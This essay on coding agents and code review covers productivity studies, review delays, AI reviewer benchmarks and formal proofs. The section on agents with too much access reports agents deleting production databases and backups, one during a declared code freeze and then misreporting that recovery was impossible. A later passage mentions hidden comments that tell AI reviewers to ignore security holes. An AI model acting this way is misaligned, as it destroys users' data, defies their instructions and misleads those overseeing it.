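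After firms adopted agents, they wrote 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had much smaller effects. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the issues that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a task tracker. The increase in resolved issues was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data ruled out anything above 12 percent. This doesn't seem to be because issues became larger, since the predicted time to resolve one stayed about the same.

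Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for more changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that average review time rose 49 percent and the share of pull requests with changes requested rose from 13 to about 25 percent. Pipeline Mag labels the article as AI-generated, but the abstract of the study it covers describes the same pattern.

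These figures explain much of why finished work barely rose. If a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, 87 passed review without a request for changes. Now it opens 123 and about 92 pass, an increase of 6 percent. The number that reviewers send back has more than doubled, from 13 to 31.

Chen and Stratton revised the study in November. Woodruff, a software architect, gives the new results in the essay *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

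| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the study | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +14%, borderline |

The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the August version's limit, so the August headline that agents produce no measurable increase in finished work is out of date. Even so, resolved issues rose by well under half as much as pull requests. Agents improved a lot between March and August 2026, which may explain the difference between the two estimates, but the sample also changed, so comparing them doesn't measure progress over those months.

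In other data, too, the gains shrink between code and finished product. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams in Faros' 2025 data that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study of public projects in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. More new apps reached the app stores, but people didn't download more apps.

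That study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimates how easily AI can replace human effort in making software. The measure, called the elasticity of substitution, is zero when one can't replace the other at all, and the estimate is 0.25. If A is the amount of AI work, H is the amount of human work and both count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

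output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work and human work both start at 1, doubling the AI work raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26 percent, because the people can't keep up. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with an elasticity this low, output soon depends almost entirely on the human work.

Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software and that some of the code may not have been released yet. Agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so part of the gap could close with time.

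### Why reviews take longer

Part of the delay may come from the number of pull requests. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time a pull request spends waiting and being reviewed is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If the reviewer can handle 10 a day and 8 arrive, that average is half a day. If 9 arrive, it is a full day, even though the reviewer's speed and the quality of the code haven't changed.

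Longer reviews also leave more work unfinished at any moment. The average number of open pull requests equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays open. A team that receives 10 a day and takes two days to approve each one has 20 open. With the increases in the November version, it would receive nearly 14 a day, take just over three days to approve each one, and have about 42 open.

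Reviewers ask for more changes, which a longer queue doesn't explain. Pipeline Mag argues that agents' drafts must need more repair, because pull requests came back more often without getting any larger. Chen and Stratton's economic model allows for this, but they didn't measure the quality of each draft.

Stricter rules could have the same effect. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. On one project, the only senior engineer who could approve changes looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. Under such a rule, reviews would take longer and lead to more requests for changes even if the code were as good as before. This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it shows that the explanation is possible, not that it is common. Reviewers may also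 have become more suspicious without any new rule, as many respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey said they were.

Firms have tried to add reviewers. In the November version, time spent on coding fell by an estimated 23 percent and time spent on review rose by 43 percent, but review still got slower. Hiring may not help much, because people who already knew the code did 83 percent of reviews.

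Chen and Stratton also simulate how the speed of code review affects software output. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 58 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341 percent. Five years is a long time in this field, so these projections are uncertain. Woodruff points out that a company can speed up review with better tests and clearer changes, or by letting people approve code they haven't understood. Both reduce the time to approval, so a manager who watches only that number can't tell them apart.

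### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools, and many of its projects were new, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

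The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Very little changed at the time of the announcement. A developer's output rose about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising, roughly doubling after nine months of use. Gains were much larger in projects started since 2022 (44 percent) than in older ones (12 percent, which was not statistically significant).

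The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the extra work was real, though they couldn't measure how useful it was.

The total number of pull requests grew faster than individual output, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests in each group still rose, to about 2.4 times its earlier level for those reviewed and 1.7 times for those with comments.

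| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes in total than before. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, and the number that people approved without comment nearly tripled. People may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that reviewers became careless. By the end, AI reviewers were looking at 84 percent of pull requests.

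The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one stayed about the same, although the company should have had to undo or repair more of its changes if the missing review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, so the AI code didn't seem to cause a disproportionate amount of repair work.

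Bug fixes grew faster than other work over the whole period. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many fixes as before, compared with 2.1 times as many new features. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects.

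### Review at the largest companies

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per human-submitted change at the company rose 106 percent within a year, and changes per developer rose 51 percent. If the two averages describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. Agents were responsible for over 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

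Meta has responded by letting software approve the changes it rates least risky. By May 2026 the software had examined more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. These caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, but the software is designed to pick safe changes, so the rate would probably have been low even if people had reviewed them.

The companies that develop the models have gone furthest in using them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. The paper also found that in leading open-source AI projects, up to June 2026, the amount of code rose while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Comments were far rarer still on code from automated accounts. People may be reviewing code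 less closely, though cleaner code could also explain the drop. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code now rarely holds the team back, but verification, review and security do, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. That is a much weaker standard than line-by-line review, because a person can steer an agent by telling it to try a different approach without reading the code. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work, which means that a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result.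 Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the person to understand it.

### Whether more faults reach users

In the November version of the Harvard study, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Since developers opened 36 percent more pull requests, the number of reported bugs per pull request must have fallen by about a quarter. Under the earlier formula for escaped errors, this means that either a smaller share of changes was faulty or reviewers missed a smaller share of the faults. Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it blindly, but withdrew the claim after reading these results.

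Two companies that sell software to engineering teams report much worse results. Woodruff (2026), *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, written just before that change of mind, cites Faros data on about 22,000 developers in which production incidents per pull request rose 243 percent in teams that use AI heavily. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.8 issues in AI-written ones and 6.5 in human-written ones. Longer pull requests tend to contain more issues, and CodeRabbit benefits when people worry about AI code.

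The Faros and Harvard results may both be right, because they count different things. A bug report can be about something trivial, while a production incident usually means something stopped working for users. The Harvard study has no data on incidents, so it can't rule out that firms had the same number of bugs but more serious ones. Its firms also pay for software to monitor their engineering and may be better organized than most.

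Large outages have become more common. The Control Plane, a publication that tracks major failures at Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services and at the internet company Cloudflare, counts 63 since 2020. Nineteen happened in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year before that. Most began with a change someone made. More changes would lead to more outages even if each change were as safe as before, but greater demand for computing power and more interdependent systems would also lead to more outages. The count doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

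### Agents with too much access

The best-known accidents involving coding agents came from actions the agents took, rather than from faults that reviewers missed. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the app's production database anyway, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then incorrectly reported that he couldn't restore the data.

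The agent could delete the data because it was working directly on the live database. The only protection was an instruction not to change anything, and nothing enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from production databases, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing the code.

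Separating the databases isn't enough if the agent can still reach the live one, and backups don't protect against an agent's mistake if the agent can delete them too. In April 2026, another agent deleted a startup's production database and every backup stored with it. According to Woodruff, this took a single command and nine seconds.

Amazon's case is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, fix a problem in a cloud service in December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment the service ran in, and the service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error rather than the AI, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Only one service in one region was affected, but Amazon began requiring a second person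 to approve access to production.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. The permissions were wrong, and the agent used them in a way that a person might not have. An experienced engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a running service, while an agent can do it in seconds. In all three cases, the damage came from a command the agent ran, so line-by-line review of its code would have come too late or not at all.

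In March 2026, the Financial Times linked outages in Amazon's online store to changes engineers had made with AI help. Amazon published a correction saying that AI-written code had caused none of them. Outsiders have no good way to settle this, since only Amazon can see the changes.

### The November 2026 Microsoft outage

On November 13, 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams services were down for nearly 24 hours. The same afternoon, American aviation authorities stopped all departures for more than four hours because of a separate network fault. Many people suspected an attack. Microsoft said there was no sign of one and that AI agents had not caused its outage.

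According to Woodruff's summary of Microsoft's preliminary report, the company released a fix in July to its gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them on. The fix contained a bug that made a server stop responding under a certain kind of load. That load did not occur for more than three months, until November 13. That day, Teams switched to a group of gateways it shared with email, nearly 14 percent of the group was already out of service for another reason, and the American working day reached its peak.

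The failure then spread by itself. If 100 servers normally run at 80 percent of capacity and 14 go out of service, the other 86 have to run at 93 percent. If seven more lock up, the remaining 79 have more work than they can handle, and each one that fails passes its load to the rest. At Microsoft, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers had stopped responding within two hours. The company couldn't fix the problem by undoing the latest release, because the faulty change was months old.

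Woodruff first used this outage to warn about unreviewed AI-written code, though he accepted Microsoft's statement and conceded that no known outage had been traced to such code. The outage is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that a bug can pass every check at a large, experienced company and stay hidden for a whole season. Woodruff and his colleagues looked for repairs only within two weeks of a merge, so their follow-up figures would have missed a bug like Microsoft's. If AI-written code contains many such bugs, some of the reassuring results from 2026 may be premature.

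A company's statement that AI agents did not cause an outage doesn't rule out that a programmer wrote the faulty line with an AI assistant's help months before. But finding AI-written code behind an outage wouldn't show that AI code is more dangerous than people's, since AI now writes most of the code at some companies. Suppose AI writes 75 percent of a company's changes, and 1 percent of them are faulty, compared with 2 percent of the changes people write. Out of every 1,000 changes, 7.5 faulty ones will come from AI and 5 from people, so AI will account for 60 percent of the faulty changes despite its lower fault rate. To compare the two, a company also has to count the AI-written changes that caused no trouble.

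## Can AI reviewers or formal proofs replace the human reader?

At the company that doubled its output per developer, AI reviewers came to review more pull requests than people did. In *The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, Monperrus argues that companies should go further and stop requiring a person to review routine changes. He reasons that agents can now do everything code review is for, that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance and can't keep up, and that a reviewer's time costs more than finding the extra bugs is worth. He ran no experiments, so his argument depends on other people's research, and some of the most relevant studies came out after his paper.

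### What code review is for

Monperrus takes his list of code review goals from an earlier study at Microsoft. The goals are to find defects, enforce a common style, pass on knowledge, and keep the team aware of how the code is changing.

He points out that an agent looking for defects can read the whole file, all the tests and the history of every function, while a human reviewer usually looks at a diff. The agent can also write a fix and test it. Formatting tools already enforce much of a team's style, and agents can also enforce conventions such as consistent names. To spread knowledge, agents can write explanations and update the documentation whenever someone merges a change.

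Monperrus is probably right about style. His case is weaker for sharing knowledge, because an explanation helps only if somebody reads it, and compulsory review at least makes one other person look at each change. He lists team awareness as a goal but never argues separately that agents provide it. He accepts that teams could lose useful conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

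He also cites a Microsoft paper that complicates his argument. It concluded that code reviews rarely catch deep bugs and are valuable mainly for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If that is true, an agent that finds more bugs than a human reviewer still doesn't replace most of what the reviewer contributes.

AI reviewers have so far done a narrower job than people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. More than 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31 percent of their comments asked about its purpose or context, and another 4 to 6 percent explained something, such as where to find an example of the project's usual method. People asked fewer such questions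 about agent-written code (17 percent of comments), perhaps because they expected less useful answers.

### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests how well AI reviewers detect bugs, using changes with bugs that people had already confirmed. About half of the 1,000 open-source tasks came from review comments in which a person had pointed out a bug that the author then fixed before merging. For the rest, the researchers took bugs that people had fixed after merging and traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them. They checked a sample of 40 bugs and judged that 37 were real and possible to detect.

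Each AI reviewer received the proposed change, its description, and the project as it stood at the time. Nobody told it there was a bug. It listed problems in order of severity, and three LLMs judged whether any of the top five matched the known bug. The table shows six of the ten models.

| AI reviewer | Caught bugs that people found before merging | Caught bugs that people found after merging | Average cost per review |
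|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Across both kinds of bug, the best rate rose from 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, to 71.9 percent for Opus 5 in July. The improvement since 2025 is even clearer. In early 2025, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview version of GitHub's AI reviewer on seven collections of code with hundreds of known security flaws. The reviewer wrote fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style.

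The October study also gives a rate of 50 percent for people alone and 82.1 percent for people and Opus 5 together. The researchers chose the tasks so that people had caught every bug in one half and none in the other, so neither rate measures how well people review. The combined rate is the average of 100 percent for the first half and 64.2 percent for the second, where only Opus 5 caught any bugs. But the table shows that each catches bugs the other misses. Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs the human reviewers had missed, and missed a fifth of the ones they had caught.

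The study didn't count false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six problems per review, and usually at most one of them would be the known bug. The others could have been real bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes, and somebody would have to find out which.

The AI reviewers did worse on the 800 company tasks, where detection dropped by up to 25.5 percent. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the diff, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. The code was also private, so the models couldn't have learned about it in training. Monperrus's evidence comes mostly from public code, so it probably overstates how ready agents are to work alone at most companies.

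When the AI reviewers failed to describe a bug correctly, they had usually opened the file that contained it. They opened that file in 95.6 percent of reviews and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but described the bug correctly in only 56.2 percent. Running the code made up only about 8 percent of their steps, though it could help. On one task, Opus 5 installed the tools to build part of the project, and so proved that a necessary file was missing from the published version.

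The models read the code without running it, which left them vulnerable to misleading comments. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, one condition didn't work as described in both the programmer's comment and the pull request description, but every model approved it.

People had 2.7 times the AI reviewers' odds of catching maintainability problems, which make code harder to change later, but less than half the AI reviewers' odds of catching severe bugs. Both differences may come partly from how the researchers collected the bugs. If a severe bug gets past review, users complain and someone traces it, but hardly anybody files a bug report about a confusing function. The collection of escaped bugs would therefore contain too few maintainability problems, which would make human reviewers look better at catching those than they are. On the other hand, the researchers left out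 comments about style and naming, so they measured only part of what people do to keep code maintainable.

They conclude that companies should let agents merge code without a human reviewer only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. This limit is much stricter than the one Monperrus proposes.

### Rules that aren't in the code

An AI reviewer can know a lot about programming without knowing what a particular business wants. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested how much this matters. The first experiment used five short functions, each with a textbook mistake at the edge of a range, such as a leap-year rule that omitted the exception for century years. Claude reviewed each function five times and caught the bug every time.

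The next five functions looked fine as code but broke the rules of a particular industry. One estimated interest rates between two known dates by drawing a straight line, whereas bond traders use a logarithmic scale. Claude missed this in all five reviews, each of which raised doubts about whether the data was in order and then called the function correct. It caught a mistake about share options in four of five reviews and the other three mistakes every time, probably because the code contained hints, such as a year that always had 365 days.

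Zietsman had to run this experiment twice because, in the first version, the descriptions inside the functions stated the industry's rules, so Claude could check the code against them. This suggests that a team with unwritten rules could easily help an AI reviewer by adding those rules to its function descriptions.

A third experiment compared four AI reviewers on five more functions. The table shows how many of five reviews found the bug.

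| What the function got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| When the natural gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel function required jets to carry a 45-minute reserve and piston aircraft a 30-minute one, which is the wrong way round. Claude missed the mistake in all five reviews, and each time stated that the swapped figures were the official rule.

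Zietsman also wrote each rule as an automated test, and these tests caught every bug, which isn't surprising because Zietsman had planted the bugs and knew what to test for. With only ten industry bugs and models from March 2026 or earlier, the exact rates mean little. Newer models have probably learned more of these published rules, though they can't have learned rules that nobody has written down.

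### When the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot

A second reviewer adds little if they miss the same faults as the first. Statisticians call this correlated error, and it is usually partial. If each reviewer misses a share m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bugs and their misses are independent, both will miss 9 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 19.5 percent (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21), so the second reviewer will catch 35 percent of the bugs the first missed, instead of 70 percent.

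The same problem arises between the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it, especially if both are copies of one model. An AI reviewer's success on old open-source code could therefore overstate how much it catches in code written by its own model. The bugs in the October benchmark go back to 2015, so people must have written a lot of that code. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an AI reviewer commented on agent-written code, and in 94 percent of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

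Using a model from another company should make the errors less similar. Gemini caught the fuel mistake that the other three reviewers missed, although two of those three were based on Claude. But none of the reviewers caught the mistake in the diagnosis codes, so adding more reviewers from this group would not have helped.

In the October benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3 percent of the bugs when it worked alone. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 60.8 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for combined reviews by three different models. Using different models therefore made no clear difference, but this was a weak test of variety because two of the three came from OpenAI. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive list of problems was cheaper than combining reviews and worked better, catching 62.7 percent of the bugs at about Sol's original cost.

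Monperrus accepts that writer and reviewer may miss the same faults. He suggests requiring several independent agents to approve each change and using specialized models to check security. Unanimous approval is safer than a majority vote because one agent that detects a fault can block the change, but it also blocks more good changes. If three agents each wrongly reject 10 percent of good changes, and their errors are independent, about 27 percent of good changes will be blocked. And if a change breaks a rule that none of the agents has access to, they will all approve it.

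Zietsman proposes writing the rules as tests before anyone writes the code, and using AI reviewers mainly for problems that are hard to test, such as code that drifts from its original design. The tests give the reviewer something to compare the code with besides the code itself.

### What developers do with AI comments

In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 56.5 percent of the code suggestions that human reviewers made and 16.6 percent of those that AI reviewers made. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from people and 14,600 from AI. Developers didn't use the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions, which people still had to read or learn to ignore.

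The researchers looked at 383 unused AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7 percent were wrong and 16.4 percent were unnecessary. In another 24 percent, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment was still useful. The adoption rate therefore understates how much the AI reviewers helped.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found much higher rates by counting how often people marked the conversation about an AI comment as resolved. In their sample of 54,713 AI comments from 341 Python projects, people had done this for 72.9 percent of comments by GitHub Copilot, 67.2 percent of those by Cursor and 54.8 percent of those by Codex. But a developer can click "resolve" to dismiss a comment they disagree with, so these rates overstate the AI reviewers' usefulness.

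Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment anyway. In 67, the developer said the AI was mistaken, and in 112, that the code was intentionally written that way. Most of the explanations in this last group came from a project's core developers, who were the most likely to know the reasons. A newcomer might have followed the AI's advice and undone a sensible decision.

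Both studies cover projects that used AI reviewers around 2025, and the models have improved a lot since. Newer models should be wrong less often, but they will still flag deliberate choices unless someone has recorded the reasons for them.

### Is human review a dead end?

Monperrus gives two reasons for calling the combination of AI writers and human reviewers a dead end. One is that people can't keep up, which the company data support. In the Harvard study, reviews took about 50% longer after firms adopted agents, even though people spent more time on them.

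His other reason is that people approve AI-written code without really checking it. Some evidence supports this. For example, silent approvals nearly tripled at the company that doubled its output. But other evidence suggests that reviewers do check the code. At the firms in the Harvard study, reviewers sent back about twice the share of pull requests they had before, and Zhong and colleagues found that conversations were 11.8 percent longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's.

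His third premise, about cost, depends on what a person would find that an AI reviewer missed. Suppose 5 percent of a company's changes contain a bug that a careful person would catch, and an AI reviewer catches 80 percent of those, much as Opus 5 did. The person would then find a bug the AI missed in only 1 percent of changes. If each human review costs $50, the company pays $5,000 for each extra bug caught, which is worthwhile only if those bugs would do serious harm.

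Monperrus could well be right about many routine changes, as long as the team can tell which ones are routine. The calculation leaves out what the reviewer learns by reading, and it depends on the company knowing how many bugs its AI reviewer misses.

He also concedes that someone could submit a change with a comment that instructs the AI reviewer to overlook a security hole, and nobody has a complete defense against this. A human reviewer who read such a comment would become suspicious.

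AI companies have begun to sell what he proposes. The tool described in Anthropic's *Code Review* posts its findings as comments and neither approves nor blocks a pull request, so a person still decides. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic reported that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it adopted the system. That increase doesn't show how many of the comments were correct.

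Anthropic's *Claude Ship* describes a newer service that goes further, in which Claude reviews pull requests, makes fixes and applies the team's approval policy so that people can concentrate on whatever needs their judgment. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its beta release in November 2026. The approval policy matters a great deal because it determines which changes a person sees. Having Claude both write and review code also makes shared blind spots more likely, unless the team adds tests or reviewers that don't depend on Claude.

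### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification can show that code is correct for every input, whereas a test checks only particular inputs and an AI reviewer gives an opinion. Somebody writes a specification, which states in mathematical terms what the code must do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from the earlier ones.

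The corrected function for splitting a restaurant bill is simple enough to verify by hand. Its specification could be that the shares add up to the total, for any bill of zero cents or more and any group of at least one person. The function divides the total by the number of people to get a basic share and some cents left over, so:

total = share × people + left_over

It then charges one extra cent to as many customers as there are cents left over, and the basic share to everyone else. Adding up what they pay gives:

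left_over × (share + 1) + (people − left_over) × share = share × people + left_over = total

This covers every possible bill, while 300 random tests could only show that failures were probably rare.

Proofs about real software are far longer. One of the best-known successes is CompCert, a C compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates its proof to 2005. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that even experts write this kind of proof slowly and make mistakes. It reports that Claude Code was surprisingly able to complete many complex steps alone, though it still needed an expert to guide the project.

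LLMs suit this work unusually well because a wrong proof does no harm. As Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*, the checker will reject it and the agent can try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so it is almost impossible for a false proof to pass. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it, and expects verification to become common as the cost of proofs falls.

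In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs in the code before it could prove the code secure.

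Formal proofs give strong but narrow guarantees. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run only one operation at a time. That rules out a common and dangerous kind of security flaw. It doesn't show that the programs give the right answers, or that they would be safe with larger inputs or several operations running at once.

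A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. This specification states the same property as the earlier random test, so it has the same gaps. For example, the proof would still hold if the restaurant let small children eat free.

The proof also depends on assumptions about how the computer behaves. The equations above hold in Python but not always in C, where a total could exceed the largest value its integer type can hold.

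Mistakes in these foundations can be hard to see. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The work took only one to two times as long as writing the paper about VEIL, and it uncovered a bug. But a mistake in the proof's foundations made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim, and the checker couldn't have detected this because the weaker theorem was still true. The team found most such problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

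A person who trusts the proof checker can therefore skip the proof and the code, and read only the specification and the assumptions. This saves a lot of effort when the specification is short and the code is long, as with compilers and cryptography. Verification helps much less with an online shop, where the hard part is deciding what should happen when a customer returns half of a discounted order. It is also hard to define formally what makes an error message clear or code easy for the next programmer to understand.

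### Leaving security-critical code unread

Some programmers have stopped reading code even though they have no proof that it is correct. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, which agents write and Stannard rarely reads. The program breaks down the text commands that people and programs use to control a computer. Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of installations, uses ShellSyntaxTree to decide whether it needs the user's permission to run a command. Netclaw can rerun a command that the user has already approved without asking, so a mistake in ShellSyntaxTree could let it run something the user never approved.

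Stannard thinks this is defensible because the program only works out how a command is put together, not whether it is safe. If a command is too complicated to analyze, the program reports that instead of guessing.

The results are also quick to check. Stannard collected thousands of real commands from Netclaw, with the correct analysis of each, and made up similar ones for a second command language. Every new version must pass every test in the collection, which takes less than a minute. Stannard also runs Netclaw, so mistakes that the tests miss usually show up within a day or two, and each one becomes a new test.

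This is a far stronger check than most projects have, but it isn't a proof. Thousands of commands from ordinary use are good evidence that the program handles typical commands correctly, but an attacker would look for a strange one that nobody had thought to include. Stannard also admits that new versions still sometimes break things that used to work. The program's refusal to guess offers some protection, but only if it detects that a command is too complicated.

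Stannard spends the time writing specifications, adding new examples, and checking whether other programmers could use the result. Stannard thinks reading the code would add almost nothing, partly because the agents know the obscure parts of these command languages better. But Stannard regards the project as a rare exception, and still advises programmers to read most of the code that LLMs write for them. Most applications hold private data and connect to other systems, so they take a lot of work to check this thoroughly.

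## How should a project be organised to keep people in control of the code?

Few teams have thousands of real examples to test their code against, as Stannard does, so they have to choose which decisions people will make and when. People can approve the agent's plan before it writes anything, approve individual actions while it works, and review the finished change, and each check catches different mistakes.

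### Adding refunds to a billing service

Suppose the online shop's support staff issue refunds by hand on the payment company's website, and the shop wants its billing service to issue them instead. One engineer will direct a coding agent and be responsible for the result. A second engineer will review the work, and the finance manager will decide how refunds should work.

The work starts with a page of written requirements, which the finance manager approves. The requirements are that staff can refund part of an order, refunds can never add up to more than the customer paid, and clicking the button twice issues only one refund. The page also has to cover discounts. Suppose a customer used a $5 code on a $60 coat and a $40 bag, paying $95, and then returns the bag. The refund could be $40, or $38 if the discount is spread over both items in proportion to their prices. Both answers are reasonable,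 so an agent without instructions would have to guess. The manager chooses $38, and the project moves to the next step only when all such questions are settled.

Next, the agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan, having been told not to write any code yet. Both engineers look for decisions that would be hard to change later, and they find a serious flaw. The service would record the refund only after asking the payment company to send the money. If the service crashed between those two steps, it would have no record of the refund, and a second attempt would pay the customer again. The engineers tell the agent to record the refund first, under a unique number, and to send that number with the request so that the payment company can ignore a repeat. At this stage the correction takes one sentence. The engineers would reject the plan if it altered unrelated parts of the service or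 if they couldn't explain why it would work.

The approved plan has five changes, which the team can test and merge one at a time.

| Change | Approximate lines, including tests | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store refunds in a new database table | 120 | Damaging existing records |
| 2. Calculate the amount to refund | 150 | Wrong amounts |
| 3. Send refunds to the payment company | 200 | Paying twice, or letting the wrong people issue refunds |
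| 4. Add a refund page for support staff | 250 | A confusing page |
| 5. Show refunds on invoices, and compare the shop's records with the payment company's every day | 180 | Wrong paperwork, or missed discrepancies |

Before the agent writes the calculation, the finance manager approves a list of examples. If the bag has already been returned for $38, returning the coat should refund $57, for a total of $95. A second refund for the bag should fail. Three $10 mugs bought with the same discount code cost $25, so refunding them one at a time should pay $8.33, $8.33 and $8.34. The agent turns this list into tests in a conversation that doesn't include the program's code, because models write better tests that way. If the manager can't decide what the result of an example should be, the team goes back to the requirements.

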